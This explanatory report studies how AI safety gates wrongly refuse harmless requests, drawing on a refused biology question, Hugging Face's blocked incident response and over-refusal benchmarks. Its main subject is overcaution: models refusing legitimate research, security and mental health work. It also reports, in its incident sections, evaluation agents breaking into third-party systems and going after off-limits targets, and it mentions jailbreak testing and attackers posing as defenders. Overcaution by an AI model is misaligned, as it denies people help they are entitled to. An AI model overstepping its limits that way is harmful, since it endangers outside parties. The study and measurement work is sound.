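# Measuring the harm AI safety gates do when they block harmless requests

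## What a safety gate is and how it can err

An AI safety gate is any check that can refuse, downgrade, delay or exclude a request, a user or a release to prevent harm. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which build the large language models behind Claude and ChatGPT, run gates because a model that helps a biologist or a network engineer can also help someone make a pathogen or break into a hospital's computers. Every gate lets some harmful things through and stops some harmless ones. Stopping something harmless hurts the person refused and often others, such as a clinician's patients, and this harm is much harder to measure than the number of refusals.

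Two scientists, Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, describe one such block in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026). Their question was about clinical metagenomics, which identifies an infection by sequencing all the DNA in a patient's sample. Most of that DNA is usually the patient's own, so laboratories can add saponin, a soap-like plant compound, to burst the human cells, and an enzyme to digest the DNA that spills out. Quick, a molecular biologist, asked several models to research how saponin acts on cell membranes and why the method works best in very salty solution. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Claude Opus 5 answered, and so did four open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. Quick graded their answers between 60% and 85%, and one of the two best cost five cents. One prompt can't show how often such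 refusals happen, but the result suggests that this one added very little safety, because the same explanation was available elsewhere for a few cents.

### The forms a gate takes

"Gate" also has a narrower meaning in software engineering. Catapang (2026), in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, uses it for checkpoints in a development pipeline, each with measurable conditions that determine whether a model moves forward or goes back. The broader meaning also covers checks on requests and people. Gates come in five common forms.

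In a trained refusal, the model itself declines a request because its developers trained it to, and no separate component makes the decision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber "jailbreak" tests, which try to trick a model into giving forbidden help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, so two people can type the same sentence and get different answers.

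A classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that reads what goes into the main model or comes out of it, and fires when it detects something in a forbidden category. The operator can then block the request or hand it to a less capable model, called a fallback, as Anthropic does with some biology questions to Claude Fable 5. A classifier block and a trained refusal can look alike from outside. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that both reach a software developer under the same label, "refusal". An extra field names the classifier's category, but it is sometimes empty.

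Identity and credential checks screen people rather than requests. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, and security professionals can apply for one of three tiers of looser access. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with two sets of safeguards, the more permissive of which is only for vetted users. At launch, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so a defender in another country could not use it even for harmless work.

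An account ban removes a person's access for every purpose. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026.

A release hold keeps a model from everyone, or from everyone in some category. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections. Governments can also impose holds. Fortune (2026) reports that US export controls restricted access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for about two weeks in June 2026.

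Developers often combine these forms. OpenAI's plan for Astra uses trained refusals, classifiers, stricter limits for risky accounts, vetted access to the strongest cyber abilities and a delayed release. Combining layers helps stop attackers because any one layer can catch a harmful request. But a harmless request also has to get past every layer, so each added layer can add wrongful blocks but can't remove any.

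### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Setting the gate's decision against what the request would have led to gives four cases.

| | The request would have done harm | The request would have done no harm |
|---|---|---|
| **The gate acts** | Harm stopped (S) | Wrongful block, or false positive (W) |
| **The gate lets it through** | Missed harm, or false negative (M) | Correct pass (P) |

"Acts" covers downgrades and delays as well as refusals, so the costs inside the wrongful-block cell vary a lot. Four ratios follow from the counts:

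- Base rate = (S + M) / (S + M + W + P), the share of all requests that are harmful before any gate acts.
- False-positive rate = W / (W + P), the share of harmless requests that the gate blocks.
- Missed-harm rate = M / (S + M), the share of harmful requests that get through.
- Precision = S / (S + W), the share of blocked requests that were in fact harmful.

The false-positive rate and precision both involve wrongful blocks, and people often confuse them, but they have different denominators. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the gate blocks, while precision is the share of blocked requests that were actually harmful.

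The threshold is the score or condition at which a gate acts. For example, a classifier may score each request by how dangerous it looks and block any that score at or above the threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, and raising it blocks fewer of both. Only a classifier that separates the two groups better can reduce both errors. Operators may set the threshold low on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of very likely benign content that the classifier blocks anyway. Gates can also be inconsistent. Constantinides reports that Claude Opus refused a test prompt asking what a *k*-mer is (a short sequence of fixed length) in the same week that it freely discussed the genomics of dangerous viruses.

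The table does not show who decides that a request was harmless. Anthropic defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside the scope of what the company means to block. If a gate blocks a request that its own written policy allows, that is a classifier false positive. But the policy itself may be too broad. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen that the vaccine protects against, so a policy that prohibits all such work will also block vaccine researchers. When a gate follows its policy and blocks a harmless request, that is a policy false positive. A company that counts only departures from its own rules will leave these blocks out. The saponin refusal could be either kind, depending on how Anthropic's rules for Opus 5.5 treat laboratory methods.

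### Why most blocks can be wrongful when the gate is accurate

A hypothetical health and biology assistant receives 1,000,000 requests a month, of which 200 are harmful. Its gate is good by most people's standards. It stops 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones.

A gate that screens 1,000,000 requests, 200 of them harmful, might block 190 of the harmful ones and miss 10. If it also blocks 2% of the 999,800 harmless requests, that adds 19,996 blocks, for a total of 20,186. Its precision, the share of blocked requests that are harmful, is then 190 / 20,186, or about 0.9%. More than 99% of the blocked requests come from people who meant no harm and would have done none.

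Nothing has gone wrong in the arithmetic, and the gate is not broken. A blocked request is about 47 times as likely to be harmful as a request picked at random. But a random request has only a 1 in 5,000 chance of being harmful, and 47 times a very small number is still small. With b for the base rate, d for the share of harmful requests stopped and f for the false-positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives the general form:

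precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

When b is tiny, 1 − b is nearly 1, and precision depends much more on f than on the share of harmful requests the gate catches. In the invented example, catching every harmful request would raise precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.2%, would raise precision to about 9%, and cutting it a hundredfold would raise precision to about 49%.

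This problem arose in computer security long before it arose in language models. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson starts with a medical example. If a test is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. He then imagines a small computer network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, with two intrusions that affect ten records each. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, its false-alarm rate must be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% are real, and Axelsson expects the security officer to stop paying attention to them.

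AI gates differ from his case in whose time a false alarm wastes, and this matters for measurement. A false intrusion alarm wastes the time of the person who runs the detector, who then has good reason to complain. A mistaken automatic block wastes the user's time, so the operator can run a gate with 0.9% precision for years without anyone on its staff getting tired of the false alarms.

Lie detectors raise the same problem. Spies are rare in any workforce, and the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) warned that an agency screening its staff might have to "stall or sacrifice the careers" of many loyal employees to improve its chance of catching one threat, or else spend heavily on investigating everyone who tested positive. The news release announcing the study, the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), said that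 the government should not rely on polygraphs for this purpose, though they do much better than chance in investigations of known crimes. The base rate is also far higher in those investigations, because they test a few suspects rather than a whole workforce.

So precision measured on one population doesn't apply to another. On a test set in which half the requests are harmful, the invented gate would have a precision of 98%, with the same classifier and threshold. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. In the original population, the invented gate makes the right decision on 98% of requests, but a gate that never blocked anything would be right on 99.98% and would stop no harm.

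### Why the two errors are not equally visible

The invented example gives the counts for all four cells of the table, but real operators have to find these counts themselves, and some are much easier to find than others.

Serious harms tend to get investigated and named. In what OpenAI calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, AI agents running a cybersecurity evaluation compromised a third party's systems. The incident shows how a company can respond to a recorded harm, although it was a failure of control over OpenAI's own agents rather than a user's request getting past a gate. OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks, tightened isolation and monitoring, and built a new test from the hardest tasks in that evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went after off-limits targets in 56% of the simulated cases, and Astra did so in none. The document reporting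 these results also warns that safety checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work that does not look related to cybersecurity, but it doesn't count these wrongful blocks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra makes fewer unnecessary refusals of harmless requests than its predecessor, also without giving a number.

Harm that a gate stops can make the news too. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips (2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked accounts because their use of its models could have supported bioweapons development. A technician who was refused an answer to a harmless question about cell membranes would probably not get similar coverage.

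After a wrongful block, the operator's log may hold a time, a category and the text of the request. Any record of what the person did next is usually kept elsewhere. Some people rephrase, some switch to another model and some give up, and the log doesn't show which of the last two happened. If the system falls back to a weaker model, the user may not notice the change or know that a better answer was possible. Bricken and colleagues note that when a classifier blocks a streamed reply before any text has appeared, the weaker model's answer starts with no event in the stream to mark the change. A developer can still count these switches by checking the final usage record, which shows which model answered.

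Bans leave more of a record, because people can appeal them. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, about one appeal in ten. That rate may not hold for all bans, because appeals amounted to only about 3.5% of bans and people who appeal are probably not typical. Many banned accounts may be fake, and some wrongly banned users surely just left. The figures also don't measure what the users behind the 42,000 overturned bans lost while they were shut out.

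The saponin case is on record because two scientists wrote it up. Unusually, they also had eight answers from other model runs, which showed what the refused person would have received. But nobody knows whether such an answer would have changed anything in a laboratory or for a patient.

This imbalance probably makes gates stricter, since people can cite each known incident as a reason to tighten them, but few wrongful blocks lead anyone to argue for loosening them. Complaints from paying customers put some pressure the other way, and Anthropic presents its looser safeguards in Fable 5.1 partly as a response to their feedback. But a patient whose doctor got a worse answer has no account to complain from. Missed harms can also stay hidden, particularly when the people responsible want them hidden, so a lack of known incidents does not prove that a gate is catching everything.

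A strict gate can be the right choice even if most of its blocks are wrongful. The invented gate blocks about 105 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. That is far too many if the 190 harmful requests it stopped would have led to nothing worse than a few pranks, but 20,000 wrongful refusals a month could be justified if one of those 190 would have ended in an epidemic. Anthropic reasoned in roughly this way when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, arguing that misuse might be catastrophic and that holding the model back would have delayed users' access by weeks or months. Whether such a choice is right depends on how much harm the gate prevents and how much it causes, and the number of wrongful refusals is not enough to work out the harm they cause.

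## How blocking a harmless request causes harm

Two of the invented assistant's 19,996 wrongful blocks might look the same in its log, even if one stopped a student who was curious about how nerve agents work and the other stopped a pharmacist who needed to know how much antidote to give a poisoned child. The harm differs because of the stakes (how much depended on the answer), the urgency (how soon the person needed it) and the next best option (what they could do instead). The next best option matters because the harm of a block is the difference between what the help would have led to and what the person ended up with, though people tend to forget this. For example, if a colleague in the next room knows the dose, the block delays the pharmacist by only a minute.

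Harm can follow from a block by six paths, and a single block may take more than one of them.

### Help that is lost, late or worse

Sometimes a person gives up after a refusal. The harm is then the difference the answer would have made, so its size depends mainly on the stakes. In many cases it is close to zero, because the person was only curious or would have done the same thing anyway. The harm is probably worst for people who had nobody else to ask. Someone who is refused may also stop bringing that kind of question to any assistant, and so lose help with later questions too.

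When help is late, the person gets it only after rewording the request, appealing, waiting for an operator to verify them or setting up a different tool. Urgency matters most in these cases. A vaccine researcher planning next year's experiments loses almost nothing by waiting a day, but an hour may be too long for the pharmacist.

A blocked request may still get an answer on time, but from a worse substitute. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 hands cybersecurity questions to an older model. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, complains that Fable 5 would not even proofread that article and required a downgrade to a less capable model. An older model can probably catch typos about as well, so this block may have done little harm beyond the irritation. The same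 downgrade could matter a great deal to someone looking for a flaw that only the stronger model would find. The harm therefore depends on how much worse the substitute is at the particular task, which a general ranking of models won't show.

The harm also depends on whether the person knows about the switch. If they don't, they may act on a wrong answer that is stated confidently, when they could otherwise have checked it or looked elsewhere. They could then end up worse off than after an open refusal, which would at least have prompted them to look for another source.

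### Conditions people cannot meet, and tools with fewer safeguards

People who can't pass an identity or credential check lose help with every request the check covers for as long as it is in place, and they can't get around it by rewording. So exclusion can add up to a large loss even when each request matters little. Their alternatives are often poor too. A big company that fails a check can hire consultants, but a volunteer who maintains a piece of free software usually can't. Exclusion is also hard to detect from the refusal rates that testers measure for cyber defenders, because people who know they don't qualify may never send a request.

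Other people move to a tool with fewer safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) relays one developer's account of using Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to fix 15 critical security bugs for $250 after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused. By that account, the developer lost very little, but the move could cause harm later. The operator of a hosted model can watch for misuse, ban an account or add a new protection, and nobody does this for a model running on a user's own machine. Willison adds that users can probably train away whatever restrictions an open model has. A person who leaves because of one refused question may stay away for all their other questions, including some where the safeguards would have helped. This hardly matters for an experienced security engineer, but it could matter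 much more for someone in a mental health crisis.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes separate evaluations by Graphistry and Semgrep of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Both found it on a par with leading US models in tests of investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities. A defender whom a hosted model refuses loses less when such a model is available. But attackers can use it too, so the hosted model's gate also prevents less harm, as with the saponin refusal. The two effects may not be equal, because an attacker chooses when to start and can set up an unrestricted model beforehand, while a defender may first learn in the middle of an attack that the usual tool won't help.

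### Refusals inside automated work

An AI agent is a model that carries out a long task in many steps, with little supervision. If a gate refuses one of the steps, the agent may stop, skip the step or carry on with a weaker model. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a team that asked two coding agents, one running on Fable 5 and the other on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for a security review of its own open-source project. Both refused. One stopped work early and the other proposed dropping to a less capable model, so the team switched.

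That team noticed both failures, but it might have missed them if the agents had been running overnight as part of a larger automated job. A report that lists no vulnerabilities can look the same whether the agent read all the code or stopped halfway, and people who trust a half-finished review may release software they would otherwise have checked by hand. The harm from a silent failure depends on how important the missing step was and how long it takes someone to notice. Even an excellent alternative doesn't help until someone knows they need it.

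### The Hugging Face lockout

The best-known wrongful block of 2026 happened at Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets. In July, AI agents broke into part of its production systems through a malicious dataset. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew that the agents were OpenAI's and were running the cybersecurity evaluation described above.

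Its staff had a log of more than 17,000 events left by the intruder. They needed to work out the order of events, which credentials the intruder had touched, and which activity was a decoy. Work like this usually takes days, so they gave it to AI agents, starting with leading models hosted by other companies. The analysis required sending those models large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished the analysis in hours.

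The disclosure did not name the models that refused. On July 27 Hugging Face followed it with a longer technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The company's staff had first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work", according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). The two models presumably did some of the analysis.

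Hugging Face wrote that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Perhaps nobody could do so from the text of a request alone. AsiaOne notes that in other recent breaches attackers had tricked models by passing off their work as legitimate defence. If a provider's policy forbids handling live attack code for unverified customers, then these blocks were policy false positives, and a more accurate classifier would have blocked the same requests. The provider did not know who was asking. OpenAI later addressed this by bringing Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, which it announced on July 21, eight days after the attack ended.

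The blocks and the switch are on record, but Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't give the length of the delay. *The story behind the intelligence*, from Cisco's security research group Talos, cites the case as one in which a refusal delayed the response to a breach. Some delay is almost certain, since people spent time on requests that failed, but it could have been twenty minutes or a day. The company wrote on a Thursday that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, so the detection, the failed attempts, the switch and the analysis must all have happened within about four days.

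It is also unclear whether the blocks made the damage worse. Early coverage said that GLM-5.2 helped fight off the attack. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) compared one such account, from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, with Hugging Face's own timeline. In that timeline, security staff disabled the component that the intruder had exploited and cut off its access to the internal network before they worked with GLM-5.2. If this is right, the refusals probably did not let the intruder get any further. They could still have delayed the search for exposed credentials and any warning to the people affected. On July 16 the company was still working out whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data, but nothing published shows that the refusals were the reason.

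Hugging Face was also lucky to have GLM-5.2 as its next best option. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged the model's overall capabilities to be similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. That put it about seven months behind, though the security tests by Graphistry and Semgrep suggest that the gap was smaller for this kind of work. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 on June 16, only about three weeks before the attack began. CAISI thought it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, so in May the staff would probably have had to use a weaker one. They also had the skills and machines to run a model with about 753 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), which many small companies don't. Running it themselves also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, on the company's systems.

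People drew different lessons from the incident. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as saying that during an active incident "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads", or flagging your account. Forlini also notes that Delangue's business is built around open models. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, said that the safeguards had "actually impaired defensive security". Hugging Face's own disclosure was milder. In it, the company called the experience "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and said it was passing its feedback to the providers. It advised other defenders to choose and test a capable model that they can run themselves before an incident happens. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Robert W. Baird, also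 opposed simply removing the safeguards and wanted providers to control who gets which capabilities. The milder readings fit the known facts better, because those facts show that a gate stopped legitimate defenders at a bad moment, but not that the intruder did more damage as a result.

### People who meet a refusal when they want mental health support

In the Hugging Face case, professionals knew that a gate had stopped them and had an alternative. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied people in a weaker position, who use language models for mental health support. In August 2025 the researchers surveyed 53 people in the United States, of whom 32 were users and 21 were professionals such as therapists, psychiatrists and peer support workers. Thirteen of the users had met a refusal while looking for support. The researchers then interviewed six users about their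 own experiences and ten professionals about two or three cases each, which the professionals chose from six collected cases. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The study defined a refusal as any reply that failed to engage with the request in the way the context called for, which included soft refusals.

Some of the blocked conversations sound harmless. One participant told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, which had not happened when he was young. It replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He felt he had lost the chatbot's support and began to wonder what would happen to the things he had told it. Another participant preferred open refusals to soft ones, because a soft refusal looks like the conversation is continuing, which makes it harder to tell what is going on.

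Participants reacted to refusals in different ways. One moved from ChatGPT to Google's Gemini, which "couldn't go as deep" but could offer some guidance. Another decided that the machine was only trying to be safe, but "still felt like nobody could help me". A third, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, was angry and sad at the time but later thought that ChatGPT had been right to recommend getting help. Another participant's earlier call to 988, the US crisis line, had involved a check on her location, and she worried that calling could bring police to the door. A refusal that ends by recommending professional help is much more useful to the man near the hospital than to her, even if the wording is the same. Tang and colleagues note that users often turned to a chatbot because they distrusted professional care or could not get it, so many of them may have only poor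 alternatives.

The professionals viewed refusals more favourably than the users' stories might suggest. They generally supported sending people to human care, and one argued from the principle of doing no harm, since nobody can know how a person in distress will take what a model writes. But they also thought a refusal could hurt. One said that a person who already felt hopeless would probably conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". Another thought that a bare crisis number could feel as if the AI was hanging up. The same professional understood why the model disengaged when a user asked where to find methamphetamine, but would have asked what the person was really after. A third described clients who feel betrayed when a therapist has to call the police and say they won't tell the therapist anything again. The therapist can try to repair that trust over later sessions, but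 this professional doubted that an AI could.

In the survey, both groups also rated example refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, with 4 in the middle. Users averaged 3.64 and professionals 4.07, a small difference compared with the standard deviations within each group (1.92 and 1.70). Together, the groups rated the long-term effects (4.07) better than the short-term ones (3.49), which fits the man who was angry first and grateful later. But these ratings are people's guesses about how a refusal would affect someone. The researchers also acknowledge that the examples came from news stories and Reddit, where bad experiences are more likely to appear.

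The study is good evidence that these kinds of harm exist, but weak evidence about how common or large they are. The participants volunteered, and only six users gave interviews. The researchers did not track participants' health after a refusal or compare them with similar people who got an answer. They also did not set out to sort the refusals into right and wrong ones, so the man who ended up grateful may not have been wrongly blocked.

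### People who never made the request

In both cases, the block can harm people who never used a model. An affected party is anyone who bears the consequences of a block, whether or not they made the request.

Hugging Face's staff made the requests while working on behalf of many other people. The company advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution, and it promised to contact anyone whose data the intruder had reached. Forlini reports that OpenAI's agents also broke into four accounts on four publicly available services, and that they used an unsecured system belonging to a customer of another company, Modal Labs, as a base for the main attack. That customer had an interest in how quickly Hugging Face's staff could read a log. A study that only counted the hours Hugging Face's engineers reported losing would leave all of these people out.

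In the mental health study, one participant with a disability said she used chatbots to save her energy for the people in her life. If a gate takes that help away, her friends and relatives may see less of her, though they have never used the chatbot and may not know it refused her. Tang and colleagues interviewed users and professionals but no friends or relatives, so this kind of harm appears in the study only where a user mentioned it.

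Affected parties can also gain from a block. In one case the professionals discussed, a user who was furious with a stranger online asked ChatGPT to write an angry letter. The user may have lost something when ChatGPT refused, but the stranger was spared the letter. If the letter would have hurt or frightened the stranger, the request was not harmless and the block was not wrongful. So deciding whether a block was wrongful requires some idea of who else was involved.

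People who did not make the request have fewer ways to limit the damage. They can't reword the request, appeal or try another model, and they usually don't know that a gate was involved. The number of people affected also varies widely. A pharmacist's question about one poisoned child affects that child and the family, but if the pharmacist is revising the antidote doses on a hospital's reference sheet, the answer affects every patient the staff will treat using that sheet.

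## Testing a gate with harmless requests

The most direct way to measure wrongful blocks is to send harmless requests to a gate and count how many it blocks. Outsiders can do this without the operator's help or reading anyone's private conversations. But testers must first decide which requests are harmless and which replies count as blocks, and testers who decide differently can get very different rates from the same gate.

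### Deciding whether a block was wrongful

In *When AI Safety Blocks Vaccine Research*, a scientist describes answering the Nigerian government's call for vaccines against Lassa fever, a viral disease that had resurged there. The scientist wanted to use the genomes of circulating strains to choose epitopes, the fragments of a virus that the immune system recognises. ChatGPT and Claude restricted their help, but DeepSeek, a Chinese model, then helped design the epitopes.

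To label such a block, a tester has to find out whether the gate's written policy allowed the request and, separately, whether answering it would have led to harm. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 still hands dual-use biology requests, such as those on virology and molecular design, to a less capable model. The Lassa request involves both subjects, so a classifier that blocked it would be following that policy. Since the answer would almost certainly have done no harm, the block would be a policy false positive. If the same classifier blocked a student who asked what an epitope is, that would be a classifier false positive, because the policy allows educational questions.

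The two mistakes need different fixes. Retraining the classifier could help the student, but the vaccine researcher needs a narrower policy or a way to get access by proving who they are. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing biomedical research to apply for such access.

The distinction also affects how to read an operator's own figures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 mentions a wider safety margin in cybersecurity that will still block some benign uses. The document counts only unintended blocks as false positives, so a harmless request blocked inside the margin might not count as one, although the company's August announcement did call such blocks false positives. A reported fall in false positives could therefore mean that the classifier improved or that the operator broadened what it is meant to block.

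Someone who knows the policy should judge whether it allowed the request, and someone who knows the subject should judge whether the answer could have done harm. Neither should see what the gate did, because a refusal makes a request look more suspicious. Ideally, the people judging harm don't work for the operator. Two people should label each request independently and be allowed to answer "can't tell". The tester can then calculate the rate with and without the doubtful requests.

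The labeller should note when a request is harmless only because of who sends it, as when Hugging Face's staff wanted to analyse attack logs.

### Recording what came back

A simple yes or no for "refused" loses much of what a tester needs to know. Four labels cover most of the replies that fall short of a full answer:

| What came back | Label | What else to record |
|---|---|---|
| An open refusal or an error message, with no help | Hard refusal | Whether the model or a separate classifier stopped the request |
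| A reply that doesn't decline but leaves out the help | Soft refusal | What the person asked for and didn't get |
| Some of the help, with the rest held back | Partial answer | Whether the person could use the part they got |
| An answer from a less capable model | Fallback | Which model answered, and how well |

Labellers should judge a reply by the help it contains, even if its wording suggests a different label. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) adopted this rule in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* because models sometimes state a refusal and then answer anyway, or agree to help and then don't. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies and agreed every time on whether the model had complied fully, partly or not at all. An automatic judge, GPT-5.5, matched the final human labels on 95 of them. But these were replies to harmful prompts, so the judge's accuracy could be different for replies to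 harmless ones.

Other researchers classify refusals differently. In *XSTest* (2023), Röttger, Kirk and colleagues recorded a partial refusal when a model called "killing time" at an airport unsafe and then suggested ways to pass the time. Li and colleagues' rule would count that reply as an answer.

How a tester counts refusals can change the result a lot. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on biology prompts at three levels of risk. The models refused 30.2% of the time by a strict definition, and 47.3% when soft refusals and missing replies were included. A tester should publish both figures.

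Testers also need to take care when a blocked request is passed to another model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how two testing companies scored Fable 5, which at launch passed blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Artificial Analysis saw this on about 8% of its tasks and included the older model's answers in Fable 5's score. Vals AI published one score that included those answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Publishing both scores is more useful, because the gap between them shows how much the older model contributed.

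Testers should also label each test request with its stakes and urgency. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of the medical help that models leave out, criticises the usual scoring for treating a refusal to tell a joke the same as a refusal to triage a patient.

### Prompts written to look dangerous

Röttger and colleagues wrote the 250 safe questions in XSTest by hand, 25 for each of ten ways a safe question can resemble a dangerous one. Examples include where to buy a can of coke and how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft. They added 200 unsafe counterparts, such as "kill a person" for "kill a Python process", because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partly refused 2%.

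A set like this is useful for finding what triggers a gate. Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that were safe because of their setting, such as a game or a sport, but only three of the 25 about public figures and places. The set's main weakness now is its age. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reported that Llama-3-70b could already answer nearly all of the questions, so a good score is little help in judging a newer gate.

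Single questions may also miss problems that appear in longer conversations. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) wrote 340 newer safe prompts, and DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused only 3.9% of them. They also placed 600 prompts in 30 scenarios that made them safe, such as a debate for an ethics course. DeepSeek-R1 used that context best, complying with more than 60% of the prompts on average, while Qwen2-VL refused about 70%.

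Cui and colleagues used models to write a much larger set. Mixtral, a model with few safety restrictions, produced 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories and rewrote each one into five prompts meant to sound alarming but be harmless. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was safe. About 80,000 passed, and roughly 1,000 of those, each refused by at least three of the largest or newest models, became a separate hard set. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found the older sets close to saturated, but on the hard set, a classifier blocked Claude Opus 5 on 17.4% of prompts and the model itself refused a further 6.2%.

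OR-Bench's weakness is that some of its "harmless" prompts may be harmful. Cui and colleagues checked the voting models against expert labels and found that the models passed 16% of the harmful prompts as safe. If a tenth of the rewrites were harmful before the vote, which the researchers consider the upper limit, about 1.8% of the final set of 80,000 would be harmful, or more than 1,400 prompts. The hard set has only about 1,000 prompts, and because it consists of prompts that models refused, a higher share of it is probably mislabelled. Nobody has shown that the hard set is mostly harmful, but a model that refuses a few per cent of it may be right to do so.

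Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) put more effort into checking their prompts in *FalseReject*. One model wrote prompts meant to sound alarming but be harmless, a second judged whether they were unsafe, and the researchers kept only those that at least one model in a test group refused. This left about 16,000 prompts, including a test set of 1,100 that people had checked. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half of the test prompts. DeepSeek-R1 complied with 87.5%, or 99.7% when the researchers also counted safe partial help as a success. The human checkers looked for prompts that a model could answer safely "when sufficient context is provided", so some may be harmless only with context that the model never received.

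None of these sets can show how often a gate blocks harmless requests in ordinary traffic. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same models on five such sets, the average refusal rate ranged from 6.2% on OR-Bench to 40.5% on FalseReject. Cui and colleagues looked for borderline prompts because random samples of natural prompts produced very few refusals.

Suppose that 4% of the harmless requests to the invented health and biology assistant mention something alarming, and that its gate blocks half of these and none of the others. It then blocks 2% of harmless requests overall, as in the original example. A test set made only of alarming requests would give a rate of 50%. To get from test results to a rate for real traffic, a tester has to weight each kind of request by how common it is:

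false-positive rate = sum over all kinds of (share of harmless traffic × share of that kind blocked)

A test set can supply the second number in each product, but the first has to come from records of real use, which usually only the operator has.

Prompt sets chosen because models refused them are more useful for comparing two versions of one gate. They are less fair for comparing different models, because a model whose refusals helped to select the prompts will look worse than an equally strict model that wasn't used in the selection. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) also points out that most of these tests treat each prompt on its own, so they can't show whether a small rewording would make a refusal disappear. Sending several paraphrases of each request would fix this.

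### Test sets for health and biology

A general set has few questions like the pharmacist's. For *Health-ORSC-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,306 harmful health prompts from older datasets and had Kimi K2 turn them into 39,886 supposedly harmless ones. They kept the 31,920 that at least four of seven moderation models judged not harmful. Their hard set contains about 1,000 prompts that at least ten of the 30 tested models had refused. GPT-5 refused 66.8% of that set, Claude Opus 4.1 50.1% and Qwen-Max 0.1%.

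These numbers depend on the final prompts being harmless, which only models judged. Human annotators checked only the categories of a sample of the original harmful prompts. One prompt that 15 models refused asks for a scheme for "reframing dermoscopy hues so they buttress an illusory melanocytic story". Dermoscopy is the close examination of skin marks, so the prompt seems to ask for a way to make medical images support a false story, and refusing it may well be correct. The prompt also doesn't sound like anything a patient or doctor would type.

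The study also shows why a low refusal rate does not mean people got help. When the researchers searched replies for phrases typical of refusals, they found that Meditron-7B, a small medical model, refused only 6.9% of the hard set. But when they had another model judge the content of its replies, fewer than 10% gave even a partial answer.

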